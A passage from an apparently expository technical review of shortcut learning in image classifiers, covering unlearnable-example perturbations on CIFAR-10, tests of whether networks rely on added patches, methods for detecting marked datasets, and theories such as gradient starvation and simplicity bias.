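Zhu and colleagues then added the patterns to photographs of other classes and compared the predictions with both the pattern's class and the photograph's class. For Regions-4, 99.87% of predictions matched the pattern's class and 0.01% matched the photograph's. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary swap test because it shows that the predictions follow the patch, not just that they are wrong.

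### Shortcut sensitivity

The tests so far count correct answers. Shortcut sensitivity instead counts how many predictions change when the patch is added to an image:

S = Pr[f(x') ≠ f(x)]

Here f(x) is the predicted class of a clean test image x, and f(x') is the prediction for the same image with the patch. In practice, S is the fraction of images whose prediction changes, so the test needs no labels. A network that relies only on the object scores 0. With ten possible patches, a network that relies only on the patch scores 0.9 if each image gets a random one, because the patch matches the earlier prediction one time in ten.

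Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, used this measure in an experiment on whether further training can correct a shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then continued training with a slightly brightened 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of every automobile image. Adding the square to 9,000 test images of other classes changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% before it had trained on the square. The comparison is necessary because any alteration changes the predictions for a few borderline images, and S counts those changes too.

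The measure also depends on the strength of the patch. In preliminary runs, S rose by 0.13 when the square was half as bright and by 0.42 when it was one and a half times as bright. S therefore describes a network together with a particular patch, so values for different patches are hard to compare.

The network recognised only 48.3% of automobiles without the patch, even though two thirds of the images from other classes kept their class when the patch was added (S = 0.335). Sensitivity on other classes measures how often the patch is enough to change a prediction, while accuracy on clean automobiles measures how much the network needs the patch to recognise the class it marks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests both with a patch for dogs, using ships with the patch and dogs without it, and maps which parts of the training images influenced the errors.

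A classifier may rely on a cue that can't be pasted on or cut out, such as the direction from which an X-ray was taken. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses an image generator to make a version of each X-ray as if taken from the other direction, then counts how many of the classifier's predictions change. The comparison also includes control images, presumably because a generator can alter more than the direction.

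### Moving perturbations between images

Wu and colleagues devised a shuffling test that works even if every image has its own perturbation. For each training image xᵢ they took the difference δᵢ between its marked and original versions. They added this difference to another training photograph xⱼ and kept the label that belonged to the perturbation:

(xⱼ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

By this scoring, a network that reads only the patch would get 100%, while one that recognises the object and ignores the patch would get about 10%, because a randomly chosen photograph belongs to class yᵢ one time in ten.

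The network trained on one-pixel data classified 72.4% of the shuffled images by the perturbation, compared with 9.8% for a network trained on clean data. With error-minimising noise, the figures were 49.0% and 10.0%. Wu and colleagues concluded that a network learns the single pixel more than it learns the noise.

The 72.4% probably understates how far the network relies on the pixel. The one-pixel method pastes a fixed colour c over the original, so the stored difference is c − xᵢ at that position. Adding it to another photograph gives

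xⱼ + (c − xᵢ) = c + (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Adding the stored difference to another photograph reproduces the patch's colour only if the two photographs had the same colour at that spot. Suppose the airplane pixel is black, with a brightness of 0, and covered sky with a brightness of 0.6. The stored difference is −0.6. Adding it to a photograph with a brightness of 0.95 at the same spot gives 0.35, a dark grey that never appeared there in training. Some of the images that didn't follow the perturbation may therefore have lost their mark, and the network needn't have used the picture to classify them. The swap test supports this explanation, since Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that fewer than 1% of images kept their own class when given the next class's pixel. A better shuffling test for this patch would paste the exact colour instead of adding the difference.

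Error-minimising noise doesn't have this problem, because it is meant to be added. But in nearly the same test, Zhu and colleagues found that 99.9% of predictions followed the noise when it was sample-wise and 100% when it was class-wise, about twice Wu's 49.0%, and it isn't clear why. Because results differ this much between laboratories, the shuffling scores are poor evidence that one kind of perturbation is a stronger shortcut than another.

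### Why held-back images hide the problem

All these tests require the patch, the original images or both. Someone who has downloaded a marked dataset may have neither, and any images they hold back for validation carry patches too. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with class-wise random noise, the network classified 100% of marked validation images correctly and 10.5% of clean ones.

The problem can stay hidden even when clean images are mixed in. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, marked half of a dataset, trained on a random half of the mixture and tested on the rest. With one-pixel marks or error-minimising noise, accuracy on unseen marked images rose to nearly 100% within a few passes through the data, while accuracy on clean images rose slowly. A single validation score doesn't show this gap because it averages the accuracy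 on marked and clean images.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with real X-rays and no added marks. They selected images so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. Validation accuracy was 97.9%, but accuracy on test images with the opposite pairing was 39.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A network that relied only on the X-ray's direction would have scored 0% on those test images, so this one also used something else.

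### Finding a patch that nobody has disclosed

Zhu and colleagues proposed two ways to check a dataset for a cue that is too easy to learn. Neither requires knowing the patch or having clean images.

The first method, Simple Networks Detection, trains a deliberately weak network on the suspect data, either a linear (weighted-sum) network or a two-layer network with as many hidden units as there are values in an image. If accuracy on the training images exceeds 70%, the method classifies the dataset as marked, because a weak network can't fit ordinary photographs that well. On clean CIFAR-10, the linear network reached 46.5% and the two-layer network 57.3%. Zhu and colleagues didn't use three layers because a three-layer network fits clean data too well for the comparison to work.

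It is easy to see why a weighted sum can read a class-wise pattern. Suppose that each of the d values in the pattern v_k of class k is randomly +ε or −ε, and use the patterns themselves as weights. An image x from class y then gets this score for class k:

v_k · (x + v_y) = v_k · x + v_k · v_y

For the right class, the last term is dε², because each patch value is multiplied by itself. This is about 3 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. For a wrong class, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and so do the picture's contributions. The right class therefore tends to get the highest score. Zhu and colleagues tried these weights, without any training, on the 50,000 marked training images and classified 49,963 correctly.

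They also proved that the marked dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

for N images and C classes. This guarantee has no force for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. With N = 50,000, C = 10 and dε² ≈ 3, the expression is far below zero, and it becomes positive only when ε reaches about 73/255. The case for detecting faint patches rests on the experiments.

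The second method, the Bias-shifting Noise Test, works as follows:

1. Split the suspect dataset at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Add 0.5 to every pixel value in the training part, or subtract 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the shifted images, without data augmentation.
4. Test it on the unshifted validation part, and report the dataset as marked if accuracy exceeds 70%.

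The change in brightness between training and testing makes ordinary photographs hard to classify, but it barely affects the accuracy of a network that reads a patch. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Linear (%) | Two-layer (%) | Shift of −0.5 (%) | Shift of +0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 46.5 | 57.3 | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| Class-wise random noise | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 99.8 |
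| Regions-4 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| One pixel | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 85.1 |
| Class-wise blur | 97.9 | 80.4 | 13.6 | 25.1 |

The bias-shift test does not detect the blur at all, but the simple networks do. Across 30 marked datasets, including versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the linear network missed six, the two-layer network missed one, and the bias-shift test missed one or two, depending on the direction of the shift. The two-layer network and the bias-shift test missed different datasets, so using both would have detected all 30.

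False alarms are harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues found none at the 70% threshold, but they had only three clean datasets, all difficult for simple networks. Handwritten digits are easy enough for a linear classifier that the first method would probably report a clean set of them as marked. A sensible threshold depends on how hard the task is, which someone with an unfamiliar dataset may not know. Even a correct alarm shows only that the data contain an easy cue, so the swap test is still needed to tell whether a particular network relies on it.

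Fainter patches can escape detection. With a version of the coloured blocks that uses 16 regions, the linear network's accuracy was 67.9%, just under the threshold, at a strength of 1/255, and 89.1% at 2/255. Marking only part of the data also makes detection harder. For class-wise random noise, the bias-shift test gave 77.5% when 60% of the images carried the noise and 65.9% when 40% did. But Huang's experiments with partly marked data suggest that patches on 60% of the images usually do little harm to a classifier, so the test can still detect marking when the share of marked images is well below what is needed to be effective.

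Data augmentation makes detection harder. Ordinary crops and flips can stop a linear network from fitting the marked images, which is why Zhu and colleagues also used a two-layer network. With stronger augmentation, including colour changes and random greyscale conversion, the two-layer network scored 27.4% on clean CIFAR-10 and 35.2% on the version with 16 regions, both far below 70%. This isn't a serious obstacle, because the person checking the dataset can leave augmentation out.

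These methods test a dataset as a whole. To find individual marked images in a mixture, Yu, Zheng and colleagues relied on networks learning marked images before clean ones. Their method trains a network briefly on a random half of the data and tests it on the other half. Images the network gets wrong are probably clean, so the method gives them a new label, such as "clean dog" instead of "dog", and repeats the process. The new labels draw other clean images away from the original classes, which widens the gap between clean and marked images.

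The detection method's average error is the mean of its error rates on marked and clean images, and guessing would give 50%. When 40% of the images carried marks, the average error was 5.4% for the one-pixel shortcut and 13.7% for the synthetic perturbations from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. When only 20% carried marks, it was 7.1% for the one-pixel shortcut but 40.0% for the synthetic perturbations, so the method could hardly find those perturbations.

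## Why does the network choose the patch over the picture?

As the example with coloured squares showed, a network can reach the same low training loss by reading the patch or by recognising the object, so the loss alone can't explain why it learns to use the patch. Most explanations assume that the patch is easier to learn, but they differ on what makes a cue easy and on why learning an easy cue would stop a network from also learning a harder one.

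### Patterns that a weighted sum can read

Some kinds of noise that spoil training lower the loss, and others raise it. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu and colleagues looked for what these kinds of noise had in common. They separated the perturbations from the photographs, gave each perturbation the label of its image, and trained linear models on them. The models fitted 100% of the error-minimising perturbations and between 91.5% and 100% of those from other methods, but only 49.9% of the clean photographs. A two-layer network fitted at least 99.9% of every kind of perturbation and 70.1% of the photographs.

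The networks that produced the noise used ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and makes a network piecewise linear. To test whether this explained why linear models could fit the noise, Yu and colleagues made new noise with networks that use a smooth function instead. Linear models still fitted 92.7% to 100% of it.

This test proves very little for class-wise patches, because a linear model can always separate ten different patterns, even if they differ by one brightness step in one pixel. It can score each class k by v_k · v − ‖v_k‖²/2, which is highest for the pattern v_k closest to the input v. The test is more informative for sample-wise noise, where the model has to sort 50,000 different patterns.

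Networks train on marked photographs, not on the patterns alone. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted linear models to both. The table compares their results with the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the same data.

| Training images | Linear fit, patterns alone (%) | Linear fit, marked images (%) | ResNet-18, clean test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | – | 53.9 | 94.4 |
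| Class-wise random noise | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Regions-4 | 100 | 100 | 10.3 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 100 | 100 | 14.5 |
| One pixel | 99.9 | 100 | 15.4 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 100 | 100 | 24.6 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 100 | 77.2 | 26.9 |
| Noise that raises the loss | 100 | 62.4 | 8.0 |
| Autoregressive noise | 39.6 | 54.0 | 13.8 |

A linear model fits every image that carries a class-wise patch, but only 62.4% of the images with noise that raises the loss. That noise still gives the lowest test accuracy in the table, so low test accuracy doesn't require linearly separable images.

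The two columns also resolve an apparent contradiction about robust error-minimising noise, a version designed to survive adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues report that it never becomes linearly separable, while Sandoval-Segura's team reports a perfect fit. Zhu's team measured the marked images and got 78.5%, which is close to the 77.2% in the table.

Linear separability is not always sufficient to spoil training. Yu and colleagues also argued that it is, because the synthetic patterns they had built to be separable did so, but a version built the same way without repeated blocks failed against crops and flips. The pattern's strength matters too, because a much fainter pattern would be just as separable by itself, but the picture would hide it. For patterns with 16 blocks, Zhu and colleagues found that the share of images a linear model could fit rose from 46.5% with no pattern to 98.3%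 at a strength of 4/255 and 99.9% at 8/255.

### What the separability theorems prove

The guarantee of linear separability that Zhu and colleagues proved for class-wise random noise has a counterpart for patterns made of blocks. Both theorems give a probability of at least

1 − NC(2e^(−nε²/18) + e^(−n/32))

for N images, C classes and a budget of ε. In Theorem 4.1, on random noise, n is the number of values in an image, d. In Theorem 4.2, on blocks, n is the number of blocks, k.

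The proof uses the patterns as weights, so the patch adds dε² to the score of the right class. The picture might still resemble a wrong pattern by chance, or two patterns might resemble each other. Suppose that the picture changes each class score by less than dε²/3, up or down, and that the product of any two patterns is below dε²/4. Then

right class: score > dε² − dε²/3 = (8/12)dε²

wrong class: score < dε²/3 + dε²/4 = (7/12)dε²

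and the right class wins. To find how often these conditions fail, the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity that depends on many independent random values is likely to stray from its average. The first exponential in the bound is for pictures that resemble a pattern and the second for patterns that resemble each other. The factor NC adds up the chances of failure over all images and classes.

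The bound has no force for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget because the first term is far too large. With dε² ≈ 3.02, it is 2e^(−0.168), or 1.69, while the second is negligible. For 50,000 images and ten classes, the guaranteed probability is

1 − 500,000 × 1.69 ≈ −845,000

Since 1.69 is already more than 1, the bound would be empty even for a single image and a single class.

The theorem on blocks is even weaker. With this many images and classes, the second exponential alone makes the bound negative unless n is at least 420, no matter how strong the pattern is. Regions-4 has only four blocks, or twelve independent values if each colour counts separately, yet a linear model fits all the images marked with it.

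A classifier that uses the patterns as its weights misclassifies only 37 of the 50,000 images marked with random noise. The theorem allows for far more errors, partly because it covers every possible image, including an all-white one. The picture's contribution to a class score has a standard deviation of ε√d, or 1.74, for a white image, but only about 0.87 for an image whose values are typically around 0.5.

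Even 0.87 is large compared with the limit of dε²/3, which is about 1, so many ordinary images probably break the proof's conditions. The rule can still classify them correctly, because the right class only has to score highest, and the patch gives it an advantage of 3.

The bound also adds up the risk for each image as if each were a new chance of failure, but the same ten patterns are used for all of them, and photographs have much in common. On a uniformly grey image, for example, the picture's contribution is its brightness times the sum of the pattern's values, so a set of patterns that works for one grey image also works for all darker ones.

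This rule makes 37 errors, so it doesn't quite separate the data, but the trained linear models in the table do. These results show only that a shortcut is available. A ResNet-18 can compute much more than a weighted sum, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it learns the animal as well.

### How learning the patch slows learning of the picture

A small example shows how one cue can get in the way of another. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using two features, a patch of strength 3 and the animal itself with strength 1. Both point to the right class in every image. The classifier has a weight for each feature, starting at zero, and its margin, the score in favour of the right class, is

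m = 3w_patch + w_animal

With the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is cross-entropy for two classes, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

dw_patch/dt = 3r and dw_animal/dt = r, where r = 1/(1 + e^m)

The error signal r is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. It is 50% at the start, when m = 0, but only 1.8% when m = 4. Both weights depend on this signal, so the classifier almost stops learning about the animal once the patch has made it confident.

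The patch's weight grows three times as fast as the animal's, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the margin, so the patch supplies nine tenths of the margin. At m = 4, the patch contributes 3.6 and the animal 0.4. The classifier then gives the right class a probability of 60% if the patch is missing and 4% if the image has the wrong patch.

A classifier trained for the same time on the animal alone would reach a margin of 1.6, four times what the animal contributes when the patch is present. Training ten times as long raises the animal's contribution to the margin to only 0.63 with the patch, while the classifier trained without the patch reaches a margin of 4.

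This classifier would still pass a removal test, because 0.4 is above zero and every animal in the example looks equally typical. Real photographs vary, and a weak preference for the right class is easily lost among other differences between pictures. Networks with several layers can also turn a small head start into a large one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, derived a growth equation for a network with one hidden layer:

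du/dt = 2‖x‖u / (1 + e^u)

Here u is the network's output in favour of the correct class and ‖x‖ is the strength of the input. The equation assumes particular starting values and that all images in a class are identical. Because u appears on the right-hand side, it grows slowly at first and faster as the network learns.

Suppose the patch and the animal each had their own hidden unit in such a network, again with strengths 3 and 1, and both outputs started at 0.001. By the time the patch's output had grown a thousandfold, to 1, the animal's would have grown only tenfold, to 0.01. The error signal would then begin to shrink for both.

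Tachet des Combes's team called this kind of interference gradient starvation. Their theorem is about how often a feature occurs. Suppose one feature is present in every image of a class and another in a fraction λ of them, and training stops when the network gives every image of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under some further assumptions, the probability that the network gives the class from the rarer feature alone is at most

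1 / (1 + e^(−λ ln((1−δ)/δ)))

If whiskers are visible in a tenth of the cat pictures and training continues to 99.99% confidence, whiskers alone can make the network at most 72% confident. If they are visible in one picture in a hundred, the limit is 52%, barely better than a guess. This matters for class-wise patches because the patch is in every image of its class, while most details of an animal are visible in only some.

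Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea by brightening all the dogs in a set of photographs and darkening all the cats. A standard deep network trained on these photographs correctly classified 100% of new photographs altered the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. They concluded that the network used only brightness. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, and bright cats and dark dogs would have been a stronger test.

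*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory further. It measures a trained network's response z_j to each feature j, and the strength s_i of each feature i. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i weakens the final response to j:

dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

The main theorem shows that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two are slightly coupled. It covers two-class problems in extremely wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their parameters. Its features are mathematical directions calculated from the network and the data. They need not match anything a person would recognise, such as a patch or an ear, so the theorem doesn't directly prove that a patch starves the animal's features.

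In the accompanying experiment, a network learns to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the groups, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When a slight shift leaves a narrow gap between them, it relies almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and another optimiser don't change this, but with a penalty on large outputs the network learns the curved boundary again. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the theory predicts that such a penalty will keep a strong feature from suppressing a weaker one.

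Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature is still there in new images, ignoring weak features keeps the network from learning accidental details of its training set. Both papers suggest this may help explain why neural networks generalise well.

### Simplicity, speed and distance

A related idea, simplicity bias, is that networks learn the simplest feature that solves the task and ignore the others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this on artificial data and on images that stack a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each feature alone is enough to predict the class. The experiments use AUC, the chance that a network scores a random image of one class above a random image of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

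Randomising the simplest feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5, even though the complex features still predicted the class perfectly. Randomising the complex features instead left the AUC at 1.00, so the networks relied on the simplest feature alone. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and with various optimisers and forms of regularisation.

This result is close to what happens with class-wise patches, but the explanation is circular unless "simple" is defined independently of what networks happen to learn. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because it had no general definition of a feature. They define simplicity bias rigorously, but for networks with one hidden layer, and ResNet-18 is much deeper.

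In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how quickly a ResNet-18 learned 25 kinds of marked data by noting when the training loss first fell below 0.5. When the network learned a pattern sooner, its peak accuracy on clean images tended to be lower. Wave-like patterns took longer to learn as they grew more complex. With the most complex, the network's peak accuracy was 76%, compared with 43% to 54% for the others.

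Part of this correlation probably comes from measuring speed by how quickly the training loss falls. If a pattern fails as a shortcut, the network has to learn the pictures before the loss can fall, which usually takes longer, so the pattern looks slow to learn. Speed also doesn't explain the results for coloured blocks. More blocks generally made the patterns faster to learn, but beyond 16 blocks peak accuracy rose instead of falling.

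Wu and colleagues measured how far training moves a network's parameters from their random starting values. They calculated the distance

‖θ − θ₀‖

between the current parameters θ and the starting ones θ₀ at the moment when training accuracy first reached 90%. A ResNet-18 trained on one-pixel images had moved much less than one trained on clean images. Error-minimising noise also led to solutions closer to the start. Wu's team takes this as evidence that gradient descent settles on a nearby solution even though a better one exists further away.

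The cats-and-dogs example behaves the same way. To reach a margin of 4, the weights have to move a distance of 4 if the images contain only the animal, but about 1.3 if they also contain the patch. Distance and speed are hardly independent evidence, because a strong cue produces a large margin from small weight changes, which lets the network reach the margin sooner and with less movement.

These accounts don't easily explain why accuracy rises and then falls during training. Trained on images with random per-pixel noise, a ResNet-18 learned a lot about the pictures before its accuracy on clean images collapsed. In the example, though, the weight on the animal only grows. Starvation can explain why a network stops learning about the pictures, but not why it gets worse at classifying them.

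Weight decay, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used in these experiments, may be part of the answer. It shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so a weight that no longer receives much error signal would slowly shrink toward zero. The last layer might also stop using features that earlier layers still detect. Peak and final accuracy alone don't show which of these happens.

### Autoregressive noise: a shortcut that linear models miss

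Patterns that a linear model can fit are easy to learn, but some patterns that it can't fit also work as shortcuts. In the 2023 tests, a linear model fitted only 39.6% of autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.9% of ordinary photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with these perturbations got 13.8% on clean test images, and the swap tests in the previous section showed that such a network relies almost entirely on the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues concluded that a shortcut can be effective without being linearly separable.

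In autoregressive noise, a rule calculates each value from its neighbours, and each class has a different rule. In a toy version with two classes, each value in class A is the negative of the one to its left, so a row is either + − + − or − + − +. In class B, each value equals the one to its left, so a row is either + + + + or − − − −. A linear model can't separate these classes because each contains a pattern and its exact opposite.

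A linear model compares a weighted sum of the values with a threshold. If one pattern gives a sum of 2, its opposite gives −2. The threshold would have to be negative for both class A sums to be above it and positive for both class B sums to be below it, so no choice of weights gets all four patterns right.

A convolutional network can solve this easily. A filter that adds each value to its left neighbour gives 0 everywhere in class A, and 2 or −2 everywhere in class B. The network can use a second filter of opposite sign, apply a ReLU after each, and sum the results to tell the classes apart. This works wherever a pattern begins and whichever sign comes first.

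The real noise is more complicated, but a convolutional network with only two layers can separate it. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* had already described the noise as easily separable in this sense and demonstrated it with hand-chosen parameters. The counterexample therefore shows that perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to be effective, but it doesn't refute the broader idea that networks pick up easy cues. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" describes effective perturbations better than "linearly separable".

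Whether a pattern is simple then depends on the network. A pattern that repeats a local rule is easy for a convolutional network to learn, even if a linear model of the pixels can't detect it. This broader idea is also harder to test than Yu's original one. Anyone can fit a linear model to a set of perturbations before training the main network, but there is no equally clear test of whether a pattern is simple enough for a ResNet-18.

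### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also uses linear models, but it claims that training on marked data makes deep networks behave more like linear ones. Creating its perturbations requires only a linear classifier and takes about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, yet they work on deep networks. Training on them reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.0% to 2.3% on a subset of ImageNet. When the experimenters moved the perturbations to other training photographs, the network predicted the perturbation's class 96.6% of the time.

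These results show that a cue designed for a linear model can mislead a deep one, but not that the deep network has become more linear. To test whether it has, the paper uses the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The method works well on functions that are close to linear near the image, so the paper treats a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of greater linearity.

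When the method changed each value by 1/255, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.3% for networks trained with perturbations on half of the images, and from 87.7% to 59.7% for networks trained on a clean subset of the data. The first fall was 16 percentage points larger. With perturbations on only a tenth of the images, the difference at this step size was less than two points. The paper then compares eight ways of making unlearnable data, each applied to half of the images. All of them increased the fall, by 9.6 to 25.4 points.

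Greater linearity is only one possible reason. A network that relies on faint patterns should also be easy to mislead with faint changes, because these can imitate the pattern of a wrong class. Autoregressive noise makes the linear explanation especially doubtful, because linear models can hardly detect it, yet it increased the fall by 25.2 points, nearly the largest increase of the eight. The paper also reports that its perturbations make networks more sensitive to input changes in many directions, which fits either explanation.

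The loss landscape, meaning the way the loss changes as the parameters change, is the starting point for Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*. They found that networks trained on marked data make smaller and slower parameter updates. To study this, they shifted the parameters of one layer at a time by a small amount and recorded the largest resulting change in the training loss:

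max |L(θ_l + v) − L(θ_l)|, with ‖v‖ ≤ 0.05

θ_l stands for the parameters of layer l and v for the shift. Ye's team calls parameters learnable if this change exceeds a threshold based on clean training. They divide the average number of learnable parameters when training on marked data by the number when training on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.16 for the one-pixel shortcut and 0.19 for error-minimising noise. The loss surface was mostly flat around these networks, and Ye's team argues that this flatness keeps the parameters from learning anything useful.

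The flatness may be a result of the shortcut instead of its cause. Once the patch has made a network very confident, small parameter changes barely affect the loss, just as the error signal in the cats-and-dogs example almost disappears at a large margin. Wu and colleagues also found a flatter surface for networks trained on one-pixel images, and inferred that such a solution would be hard to escape. That might explain why the shortcut persists, but not how the network reaches the flat region in the first place.

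The ratio also matches test accuracy poorly on larger photographs. On a subset of ImageNet, it was 1.43 for the one-pixel shortcut and 1.80 for Yu's synthetic perturbations, so the networks trained on marked data had more learnable parameters than those trained on clean data. Yet their accuracy on clean images was only 3.3% and 4.4%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the richer photographs may account for the high ratios, and they take the mismatch as evidence that test accuracy is a poor measure of unlearnability. It is at least as likely that their ratio doesn't capture why the networks fail.

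They also argue that shortcuts are only part of the explanation, because existing perturbations do little harm when a network has to learn several tasks at once. They trained networks on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and divide images into segments. But we would expect the same result if shortcuts were the full explanation. A pattern tied to the class of a scene gives no information about the distance to each object, so the network still needs the picture to estimate depth, and keeps learning from it by correcting its errors on that task.

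## How consistent must the patch be, and does the type of network matter?

If a patch stops a network from learning about the pictures by removing most of its error, the patch should work less well when some error remains. This happens when some images have no patch, or when the patch varies so much that it no longer identifies the class. The type of network may also matter, since a cue that one design learns easily can be hard for another to learn.

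### Marking only some of the classes

Someone who owns some of the photographs in a dataset rarely controls every class. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu's team added synthetic perturbations to all training images of one, three or five randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes and left the other classes unchanged. The table shows how well a ResNet-18 trained on these images classified clean test images. The last column is the average over all ten classes, calculated from the other two columns.

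| Marked classes | Accuracy on marked classes (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) | All ten classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 94.7 | 85.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 94.0 | 66.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 93.2 | 48.1 |

Error-minimising noise gave almost the same results, with 1.1% to 3.1% on the marked classes and at least 93.8% on the others.

Accuracy on the marked classes is much lower here than the 13.5% the same network got when all ten classes carried perturbations. If only automobiles have a patch, the network can treat a missing patch as a sign of another class. A network presumably did this when Malhotra and Bowers added a single pixel to the images in three of the ten classes.

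One experiment tested whether a network that has to recognise objects in seven unmarked classes would use the same kind of features for the three marked ones. It didn't, even though it classified nearly 90% of the images in the unmarked classes correctly.

With only two classes, every misclassified image is assigned to the other class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes an experiment in which every training image of a sheep had a red square and no image of a cow did. The trained network often classified sheep without the square as cows. On one of these images, Grad-CAM, a common method for showing which parts of an image influenced a prediction, mostly highlighted the sheep. The network made the error because the square was missing, so no map of that image could show the cause.

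Marking can work even when the marked classes are a tiny part of the dataset. In Yu's face-recognition experiment, the 50 people with marked photographs were less than 0.5% of the people in the dataset, yet the network recognised only 13.6% of their clean photographs, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The effect therefore depends on how much of a class the owner can mark, and hardly at all on the size of the rest of the dataset. This suits people who want to protect their own faces, provided that the training set contains no unmarked photographs of them.

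### Marking some images of every class

The results are very different when the marked images are spread over all classes. Yu's team marked a random share of the CIFAR-10 training images, then trained one network on all the images and another on only the unmarked ones.

| Share marked (%) | Unmarked images only (%) | With synthetic perturbations on the rest (%) | With error-minimising noise on the rest (%) |
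|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| 80 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| 50 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| 20 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 94.1 |

Yu's team considers the perturbations effective in this setting because the marked images add so little. With 90% marked, the 45,000 extra images raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Clean images would have raised it by about 12 points, to 94.7%. But the dataset was still useful, since the classifier reached 85.7% accuracy with only 5,000 unmarked images. Owners who mark their photographs can therefore keep a developer from gaining much from them, but can't stop the developer from training a working classifier on everyone else's.

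The cats-and-dogs example from the previous section helps to explain this. Suppose that a share q of the images carry the patch. The margin is 3w_patch + w_animal for a marked image, as before, but only w_animal for an unmarked one. The weight on the animal now grows at the rate

dw_animal/dt = q / (1 + e^(3w_patch + w_animal)) + (1 − q) / (1 + e^(w_animal))

The part with q comes from the marked images and almost disappears once the network has learned the patch. The part with 1 − q comes from the unmarked images and doesn't contain w_patch, so the patch can't reduce it. The network therefore keeps learning about the animal as if it had only the unmarked images.

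If training runs long enough for w_animal to reach 4 on entirely unmarked data, it reaches only 0.6 when all images are marked and about 1.9 when 90% are. Training on the unmarked tenth alone, with the same number of passes, gives 1.6. The marked images help slightly because the network learns a little about the animal from them before it comes to rely on the patch. This could plausibly also explain the 3.1 points in the table.

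Marking every image in a class removes this protection for that class. No training image shows an automobile without a patch, so a network that can't recognise one never gets a training error that would correct it. Unmarked images of the other classes don't help, since training on them lowers the automobile score for pictures without a patch.

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, found a larger effect of partial marking. They varied the share of training images that had a class-specific pixel and tested a VGG-16 on images without it. Accuracy was around 90% after training on unmarked images and around 70% when 90% of the training images had the pixel. It was still below the unmarked level when 70% had the pixel. They didn't train a network on just the unmarked images from each mixed set, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the pixel and how much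 from having fewer useful images.

Weight decay, which people use to help networks generalise, made their results worse. This fits the previous section's argument about distance, because a penalty on large weights favours cues that need only small weights.

### How a rare patch can still mislead

Accuracy on clean images recovers quickly as the share of marked images falls, but the patch can still work as a trigger at much lower shares. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* measures both effects on three CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, ships and automobiles), with a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the dog images. The experimenters trained a small convolutional network from scratch at each of 17 shares between 0% and 100%, then tested each network on dogs without the square and ships with it.

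As the share of training dogs with the square rose, accuracy fell quickly on ships with the square, which the network began to classify as dogs. Accuracy fell much more slowly on dogs without the square, which the network could still recognise until nearly all the training dogs had one.

Two probabilities account for the difference:

P(dog | square) = 1, and P(square | dog) = the share of dogs marked

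No ship or automobile had the square in training, so even a rare square is a perfectly reliable sign of a dog. This is why adding the square to a picture of a ship can make the network label it a dog. But as long as many dogs have no square, the network needs another way to recognise them.

The experimenters also checked whether their attribution method would find the square. For each share of marked dogs, they took five ships with the square and found the ten training images that did most to push the network towards the wrong answer on each ship. They then selected the most influential tenth of the pixels in each of those images. The proportion of these pixels that lay inside the square grew with the share of marked dogs. This agrees with the accuracy results, though it rests on only 50 maps per share.

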